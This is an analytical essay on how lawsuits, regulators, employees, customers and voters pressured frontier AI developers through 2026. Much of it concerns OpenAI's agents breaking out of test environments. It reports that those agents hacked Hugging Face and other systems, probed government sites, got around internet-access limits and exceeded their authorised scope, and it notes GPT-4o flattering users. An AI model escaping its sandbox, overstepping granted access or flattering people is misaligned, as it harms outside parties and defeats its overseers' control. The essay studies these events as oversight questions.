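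Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida later asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. If a court granted the order, Florida would have used a consumer-protection case to impose a restriction that no American legislature has enacted.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and that long passages in their complaints are identical. Filing separately lets each attorney general put the case before a local jury, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*.

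The states' main claim is that OpenAI deceived consumers by marketing ChatGPT as safe. Zweifel-Keegan summarises Arizona's version, which has five parts:

- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight.
- It hid design features that make users dependent, such as flattery and a humanlike manner.
- It released an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
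- It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
- It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

Other states add their own claims. Arkansas alleges negligence and defective design, and Montana alleges that OpenAI collected children's data and precise locations without consent.

Most of these claims have little to do with catastrophic risk, but some of the remedies do. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adds certain safeguards. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A judge may hesitate to impose that ban in a case about marketing,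 since there is no agreed test for such alignment.

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that it would rather work with states on industry-wide policies. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, alleging that the chatbot gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

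*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta settled similar state claims about children and social media for $18 billion in August 2026. Newsroom America reports that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, so the two figures presumably cover different things. The larger sum is 15 times Larkfield's maximum European fine, which suggests that old consumer laws can threaten a developer more than new AI laws do. But Meta settled years after the first states sued, and OpenAI may release many more models before any of the cases against it reaches a verdict.

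### California's suit over the agents' attacks

Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the case most closely tied to frontier safety, because it concerns how OpenAI tests its models rather than what ChatGPT tells its users. He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law through both its assurances about its testing and its agents' entry into other organisations' systems. His other claim is that the testing amounts to a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community.

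Bonta did not sue under SB 53, but he might still raise it, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes. He may have preferred the older laws because they offer more remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, while he wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes, return money or property, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

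He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state names two OpenAI entities as defendants and leaves room to add others. If the court treated each of about 80 incidents as one violation, the two would together owe about $400,000. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every five minutes. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person whom OpenAI misled. Either way, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

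OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and called it a "warning shot". The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK rightly notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The two sides disagree about how serious the other incidents were. OpenAI told Myrow that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, a month before that attack.

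They also disagree about what OpenAI should have foreseen. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a test environment with known weaknesses. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also cites nearly a decade of the company's own warnings about cyberattacks by AI. A general warning doesn't prove that OpenAI knew this environment was unsafe. Internal messages might prove it, which is one reason discovery could be important.

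OpenAI and the state also dispute how openly the company has answered questions. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times. A judge can settle this dispute more easily than the questions about safety, by comparing what the state requested with what it received.

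OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its controls in the months before Bonta sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused those changes. The investigations and the fear of another attack may have encouraged the company to keep strengthening its controls. If the lawsuit changes OpenAI's conduct, the clearest sign will be a step the company had resisted, such as giving outsiders a right to inspect its test environments.

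OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out is a fair point about equal treatment, but a weak defence if the state can prove that OpenAI misled people. Days before California's lawsuit, Public Citizen and other groups sued Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI's Grok, as well as OpenAI, and demanded a pause in further AI development. *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a summary of an American report in the Russian trade publication Sostav, describes the groups' argument that the companies can't adequately control the systems they build.

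### Federal and European inquiries

An investigation lets officials demand information, but it doesn't mean they have found a violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, the day the eight states sued. Zweifel-Keegan, citing Axios, writes that the agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Myrow notes that the FTC's inquiry covers the whole industry and that such investigations can take years.

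| Action | Date in 2026 | Stage by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | 1 June | Lawsuit, with a request for a temporary order |
| 42 attorneys general, OpenAI's business practices | 12 June | Subpoena |
| 15 states, the Hugging Face attack | August | Demand that OpenAI preserve its records |
| Eight states against OpenAI | 14 October | Eight separate lawsuits |
| FTC, OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 October | Demands for documents |
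| Texas against OpenAI and Altman | 23 October | Lawsuit |
| California against OpenAI | 16 November | Lawsuit, no ruling |

None of these actions appears to have led a court to find that OpenAI broke the law. But even the demand to preserve records has some value, because it makes deleting an embarrassing message riskier for anyone at the company and so keeps evidence available for later cases.

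The European Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer of general-purpose models under the AI Act yet. Its first step is usually a request for information, which implies no wrongdoing. A developer that gives false or misleading answers can be fined up to 3 percent of its revenue for that alone, a far larger penalty than it risks under California law for breaking its own framework. If the Commission finds a serious risk in a model, it can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

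## How publicity, employees, customers and voters put pressure on developers

Bad publicity can put pressure on a developer much faster than a court can. But an article about a company's safety record matters only when it reaches people who can withhold something the company needs.

| Group | What it can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Revenue | They notice faults that affect them more than risks to strangers |
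| Employees | Their labour and what they know | Much of their wealth may be in the company's shares |
| Investors and insurers | Capital and insurance cover | They care mainly about losses that would fall on the company |
| Voters | Political permission: the laws, permits and official goodwill that a company needs | They choose between candidates on many issues at once |

### Customers, investors and insurers

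In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. The company responded by withdrawing the update, starting three days after its release. Some of OpenAI's testers had already felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had gone ahead because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

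That August, however, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many people who had grown attached to the older model demanded it back, even though it was known for flattery. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Customers evidently have influence, but they use it to get a product they like, which may or may not be safer.

Business customers could ask for more, for example by refusing to sign a contract until an outside tester has examined the model. The leading models are similar, so these customers can switch developers fairly easily. This gives them leverage, but it also lets them move to a developer that asks fewer questions and charges less.

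Investors have sometimes used their influence to weaken outside control. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and OpenAI's largest new investor, led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025 and could cut it to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. While the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI therefore had a large financial incentive to complete it.

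An insurer could act as a kind of private regulator by refusing to cover a developer that skipped certain tests. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that insurers were reluctant to cover OpenAI and Anthropic fully against large claims, and that both companies had considered setting aside investors' money instead. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so its insurers and investors have no financial reason to worry about damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

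### What employees can do

Employees have the most direct power over a developer, because it can't easily replace them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees had used their power to reverse a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee him.

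Companies find it harder to control what insiders disclose, though OpenAI tried. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company required departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, often worth a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned the month before, refused, even though the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

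Altman said within a day that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, including some documents with his signature. Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares and released most of them from the promise.

Outside pressure almost certainly caused this change. OpenAI had used the agreements for years, dropped them within days of the article, and gave an explanation that embarrassed its chief executive. The article was so effective partly because it showed every current employee that their own shares were at risk, at a time when rivals were eager to hire them. The concession was also easy to make, since OpenAI lost neither revenue nor time. It let more people speak, though it didn't directly make any model safer. Within weeks,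 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly demanded a right to warn about AI risks.

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of AI development. The companies endorsed it, though endorsing a letter is much easier than delaying a model. The Hugging Face breach also became public that month, so the letter's influence would be hard to separate from the effect of the breach.

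Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used nearly the same phrase in September, and at the end of November he and the heads of OpenAI renewed their calls for slower development in separate posts. Albeu's *OpenAI dhe Anthropic kërkojnë sërish kufizime për modelet e inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian news report, reports that both companies said they had voluntarily taken costly steps to delay their most advanced models. They want industry standards that would push other developers to do the same.

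Such standards could also protect the companies from competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held". But he points out that both companies are vulnerable to cheaper models, many of them Chinese, that customers can run on their own computers. A delay that costs a company money is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than a call for rules that would also bind its rivals.

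Safety advocates disagree about whether worried employees should resign. The essayist Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause but doubts one will happen. He opposes telling employees to quit or companies to stop on their own, because if the race continues anyway, the leading companies will have lost the people most likely to make the models safe. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works.

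Kokotajlo's resignation and refusal to sign helped expose the agreements, which supports Mowshowitz's view. But this is only one case, and successful resignations are easy to see. When a careful researcher stays and quietly talks her colleagues out of a bad decision, people outside the company may never hear about it.

### Why companies restrain themselves before a law arrives

Companies sometimes adopt a safeguard so that voters won't demand a stricter one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains why this can work. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, so people will do it only if they expect the law to improve things enough to justify the campaign. A company can prevent the campaign by making enough of the improvement itself.

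Suppose a proposed law would make Larkfield, a fictional developer, add safeguards worth 100 to the public, and campaigning for the law would cost 30.

1. If Larkfield does nothing, the public gains 100 for a cost of 30, so people campaign and the law passes.
2. If Larkfield voluntarily adds safeguards worth 70, the law would bring only 30 more. The campaign is no longer worthwhile, and Larkfield has avoided the most demanding part of the law.
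3. If a scandal makes people angry and easy to organise, a campaign might cost only 10. Larkfield then has to offer 90.
4. If the president is likely to veto the law, so that a campaign has only a one in four chance of success, the public can expect to gain at most 25 from a campaign that costs 30. Larkfield can go back to doing nothing.

In the second case the public is no worse off than with the law, because it gets 70 without paying for a campaign. The fourth case shows why this kind of restraint may not last. An AI company can quickly delete a promise from its website, whereas a factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it.

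Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation led companies in the United States to cut their releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of that threat, and found that releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to such groups. Customers and employees in those states may also have cared more about the environment, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole difference.

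The theory fits some of what AI companies have done. They published safety frameworks while governments were considering regulation, and several weakened their pledges to pause while the federal government opposed new rules. Competition between the companies could explain the weakened pledges just as well.

Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro provides a small test of public pressure. The campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and 60 British parliamentarians signed it in August 2025. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November and published the model card the same day.

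The parliamentarians may have helped, but they had no British law on frontier AI to enforce. The better explanation is probably the launch-day deadline in California's SB 53, which was enacted in September and would apply from January.

### Disclosure and response after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The aftermath is the best-documented example of a frontier developer slowing down under scrutiny.

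| Date in 2026 | Disclosure or response |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a break-in |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, tells Hugging Face a day later and then discloses publicly that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI suspends training of the research model involved and related models |
| 29 July | OpenAI names the outside organisations that are helping it to investigate |
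| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 20 September | An agent in another training run gets around limits on its internet access |
| By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools |
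| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The first dates for OpenAI come from Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The date of the suspension, 25 July, comes from Libertatea's *Povestea celor 12 zile în care OpenAI a pierdut controlul*, a Romanian account based on The Verge. Libertatea dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July, a day later than Avcioglu does.

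OpenAI could hardly have kept its part in the attack secret for long. The victim, Hugging Face, was a well-known company with skilled engineers and its own records of the attack. It had already disclosed the attack, and by 29 July it had published its own technical account, which Fortune (2026) described. A breach that stayed inside OpenAI's network would have left no outside victim to report it.

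The independent review was also limited in scope. In an update to its original notice, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood would assess how the models had behaved and that CrowdStrike, a security company, was checking OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done. METR and Redwood published 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

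That restriction matters because the trouble started weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this in its own report, but the public has to rely mostly on the company's account of those weeks.

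OpenAI promised stricter limits on network access, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. Libertatea reports that a new round-the-clock system would alert researchers to a serious incident within 30 minutes. OpenAI had taken about a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's own alarm probably explains the first pause. The company suspended training four days after its public disclosure, before any state is known to have demanded its records. It also had a self-interested reason to stop without a regulator's order. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had compromised part of its own research infrastructure.

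Outside pressure better explains how much OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI could have fixed its test environments without publishing a long report or inviting METR and Redwood to write another. By late August, Hugging Face had given its own account, 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve its records, and investors were assessing the company, which had filed to sell shares. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of July, also halted some of its riskier tests for several weeks. The same kind of event may simply have frightened both companies.

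The cause of the September pause is less clear. OpenAI's report points to the agent that got around its internet limits on 20 September. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed that probing only hours before the pause. If embarrassment over the government sites was the reason, outsiders deserve more of the credit.

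Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice than the short pauses, since OpenAI gave up a release planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Even so, the September incident happened after OpenAI had announced its new safeguards and restarted its largest training run, so the first round of changes didn't solve the problem. California has since sued over the original breach, which will make it even harder to distinguish OpenAI's own caution from its lawyers' advice.

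### What people say in opinion polls

Many Americans are worried about AI, though the share varies with the question. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10 percent said they were more excited than concerned. In addition, 57 percent rated the risks of AI to society as high, and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), a press release from EIN Presswire, collects these and other figures.

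Poll questions about catastrophe produce especially unstable results. YouGov, a polling company, found in June 2025 that 43 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might cause human extinction. That December it found 77 percent concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity. The wording probably explains much of the difference. "A risk to humanity" can include mass unemployment or a flood of fake news, so many more people will say it concerns them.

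The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). The report suggests that people come to worry about losing control of AI through concerns they already have, such as jobs and mental health. If so, campaigners who start with AI escaping its developers' control may lose people who would have listened if they had started with their children's prospects.

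People answering these questions don't have to choose between issues, so someone can say they are "very concerned" about AI, inflation, crime and the climate in the same interview. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1 percent mention AI.

### The part AI played in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that developers use to train and run AI models. Polls give a more complicated picture of the result than some campaigners, who have treated it as a vote against the AI industry.

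| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How important were AI and data centres in your vote for Congress? (NBC exit poll) | 23 percent said crucial and 33 percent said a major factor |
| What is the most important issue in your vote for Congress? (New York Times/Siena, October) | Less than 1 percent said AI and data centres |
| How do 11 issues rank in importance? (Gallup) | AI and data centres came tenth, ahead of climate change |
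| Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? (NBC exit poll) | 76 percent said yes |

The NBC figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and the other two from *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation. The figures are compatible, because a voter can call AI a major factor along with five other issues and still choose the price of food when she has to name only one.

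Putting AI and data centres in the same question makes the answers still harder to interpret. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll cited in the EIN release, 72 percent of voters who opposed new data centres gave electricity costs as a reason and 64 percent gave water use. A voter worried about water and one who fears a rogue model would give the NBC pollster the same answer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) accept in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress, although their organisation would have reason to claim a victory.

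Another, simpler explanation for the Democrats' success is that the election was mainly a referendum on President Trump and the economy, as exit polls from CBS News (2026) suggest. In the AP Voter Poll, which Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026) cites, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue.

The local votes on data centres are better evidence, because voters were deciding only that question. Opponents won 44 of 45, by Hiscott and Hendrycks's count. Cato notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only tightened planning rules. But the opposition includes voters from both parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also didn't want a new data centre in their area, though they voted mainly for Republican candidates.

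Some politicians changed their positions on data centres before the midterm elections. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in September he ordered officials to stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to a Democrat who called the order an election-year pause. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, opposed a moratorium but then supported one after his Republican opponent attacked him over it. According to the Associated Press article *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 32 of 34 winning governors support stronger regulation of data centres and 12 of them support a ban or moratorium.

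Scripps reports that shares in companies connected with AI data centres fell as the election results came in, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, lost 7 percent. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. This looks like an attempt to prevent a stricter law, though OpenAI must have been preparing the document before the vote. The commitments deal with data centres, because that is what voters were angry about, and don't change how the company tests its models.

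The new majority in Congress could still investigate safety. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Senator Ed Markey promises technology executives many subpoenas. Committees could use them to get internal documents that a state attorney general might wait years for. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* shows that campaign funds on both sides of the regulation debate backed many winners, so the success of particular candidates is weaker evidence of public opinion.

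### Whether public opinion decides anything

Some safety advocates now think the main obstacle is a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. They argue that companies aren't using the safety measures that already exist. In mid-2026, Anthropic had the highest rating from SaferAI, at 35 percent, but a company that copied the best practice of every developer would have scored 59 percent. If companies aren't adopting these measures because they are racing one another, more research won't change that, but a government could require them to adopt the measures.

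These advocates also doubt that an accident alone will persuade officials. An official who has never thought about loss of control may treat a break-in by AI agents as an ordinary hacking problem and ask for better passwords, so someone needs to explain the larger danger beforehand, probably several times.

Persuading voters could be slow. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign leaflets, calls and visits had, on average, almost no effect on whom people voted for in American general elections. In their later experiments, longer personal conversations did change attitudes, but only slightly. But advocates don't need to persuade the whole electorate if they can reach the few hundred officials who write and enforce the rules.

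Because those few officials matter so much, sceptics doubt that the public has much influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with the wishes of ordinary citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. They found that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence on what the government did after accounting for the other groups. Peter Enns and other critics replied that people with middle and high incomes usually want the same things. Ordinary people may therefore often get their way, even if the study can't show that their opinion was the cause.

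Events in 2026 give the sceptics some support. A few executives decided when OpenAI would pause and restart, and a few federal officials took Anthropic's best models off the world market for weeks. Both groups acted without a public vote or poll. President Trump prefers to let the industry regulate itself, and he can veto any bill the new Congress passes.

But officials and executives were also reacting to the public, or to how they expected the public to react. Abbott changed his policy on data centres because an election was coming. Voters had the most influence when they cared strongly about a local issue and an official could act on it without the federal government's agreement. Most voters have no strong opinion yet on the testing of frontier models, so executives and officials have much more freedom to make those decisions themselves.

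## How oversight can make developers behave worse

A developer under pressure can respond by making its models safer or by making evidence that they are unsafe harder to find. It may avoid looking for problems, make vaguer promises, work only on what outsiders measure, or keep quiet because candid companies get worse press. Honest disclosure can also do harm if it helps rivals race. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because its staff have explained at length why the company rewrote its safety policy.

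### Anthropic's original policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous skill, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and theft than ASL-2, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that if it couldn't meet the required level, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models.

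*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also let it do so if any rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

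Anthropic (2026) reported mixed results from the policy when it announced the rewrite. To meet ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, the company had built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly didn't happen, because nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

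### Not looking for bad news

The more a bad result would harm a company, the stronger its reason not to find one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says the old version had this effect. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause while its competitors carried on. Gallagher quotes him as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities.

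Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He had spent a year arguing for the rewrite, so he had a motive to stress the old policy's faults. But admitting that staff felt pushed to underrate a danger is embarrassing for a company, which makes his account more believable. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, but not that it changed a result.

Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows how much room for judgement there was. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that the model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It added that this capability was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in the rewrite.

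Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, thinks a hacking test has a 30 percent chance of revealing a dangerous skill. If it does, Larkfield's framework would keep the model off the market for four weeks, at a cost of $308 million. Running the test therefore costs about $92 million on average, while skipping it risks a fine of up to $1 million in California.

A company may also run the test but keep the result out of its files. In the early 1970s the cigarette maker Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne, where it studied the toxicity of second-hand smoke. Pascal Diethelm and two colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2005 that the company published little of the most damaging work. They also quoted handwritten notes attributed to one of the company's research directors about keeping documents in Cologne and destroying letters sent to his home.

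Regulators can remedy this by punishing a missing test more heavily than a bad result, or by letting outsiders run the test. They can also reward people for reporting problems. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. An AI version would also have to exclude deliberate concealment.

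### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic dealt with the pressure by dropping the pledge that caused it. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, but its recommendations for the industry now include the tougher security it had pledged, which is meant to stop thieves backed by a foreign government.

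Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and give the company's reasons for going ahead.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

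- Test results were too ambiguous to make a convincing public case that a model was dangerous.
- The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
- A single company couldn't meet some of the higher requirements. The research institute RAND had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The company also made the familiar argument that stopping alone would let careless rivals set the pace.

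Critics accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People had taken jobs at Anthropic and held back criticism partly because of such assurances. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version of the policy, conceded that the early text and many colleagues had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

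Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change early was better than breaking the pledge when it mattered. But he thinks Anthropic now has only statements of intent, and he has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so significantly hurts the company. Gallagher objects that the original policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, which is an argument for binding every developer.

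Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer dropping the pledge openly and value the new reports on internal models, but still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency.

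The rewrite makes it easier for developers to be honest, since a frightening risk report no longer triggers a pause. But it also removes a reason to finish the safeguards on time. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and annoyed managers to create enough pressure to meet the deadlines. That may be true at a company whose staff care about safety, but relying on it would be a poor rule for other companies.

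Later revisions gave outsiders more say but did not restore the pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But it promises to delay a model only if the model could roughly replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and only if there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similar one. So the promise doesn't apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The policy requires outside review only for models that capable, and only when Anthropic has removed important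 information from the public report.

### Vaguer promises once promises carry legal risk

A company has a reason to promise less if breaking a promise can lead to a fine, as it can under California's SB 53. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

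The compliance framework sorts risks into tiers and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Gallagher objects that it attaches no binding safeguards to those tiers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also objects that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly steps it had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

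Anthropic explained that its voluntary policy should reflect best practice even where this differs from the law. The voluntary policy is about threats to human survival or global stability, while the California law also covers much smaller disasters. The compliance framework also covers hacking and nuclear threats, which the rewritten policy dropped. These differences are a good reason to write two documents, but they don't explain why the legally binding one contains weaker promises.

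In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it publicly abandoned its best-known commitment. The law did not apply to that pledge because it was in the voluntary document.

Legal risk has made companies in other industries say less too. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 American lawsuits, filed from 1996 to 2005, in which shareholders accused companies of misleading them. In 2009 they reported that the companies gave investors less information after being sued, even though Congress had given forecasts extra legal protection in 1995. Other factors, such as worse business prospects, may have contributed, but they found no evidence that the lawsuits had improved the companies' disclosures.

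Heavier fines alone would make this worse. Gallagher argues for minimum standards on what a framework must contain, since an auditor who checks a company against a framework with little in it will probably find that the company complied. Legislators could combine these standards with legal protection for ambitious goals that a company clearly labels as goals, because companies will stop stating such goals if every one can lead to a lawsuit.

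### Working on what outsiders score

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see danger signs that the adjustment misses. Surgeons could therefore improve their scores by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

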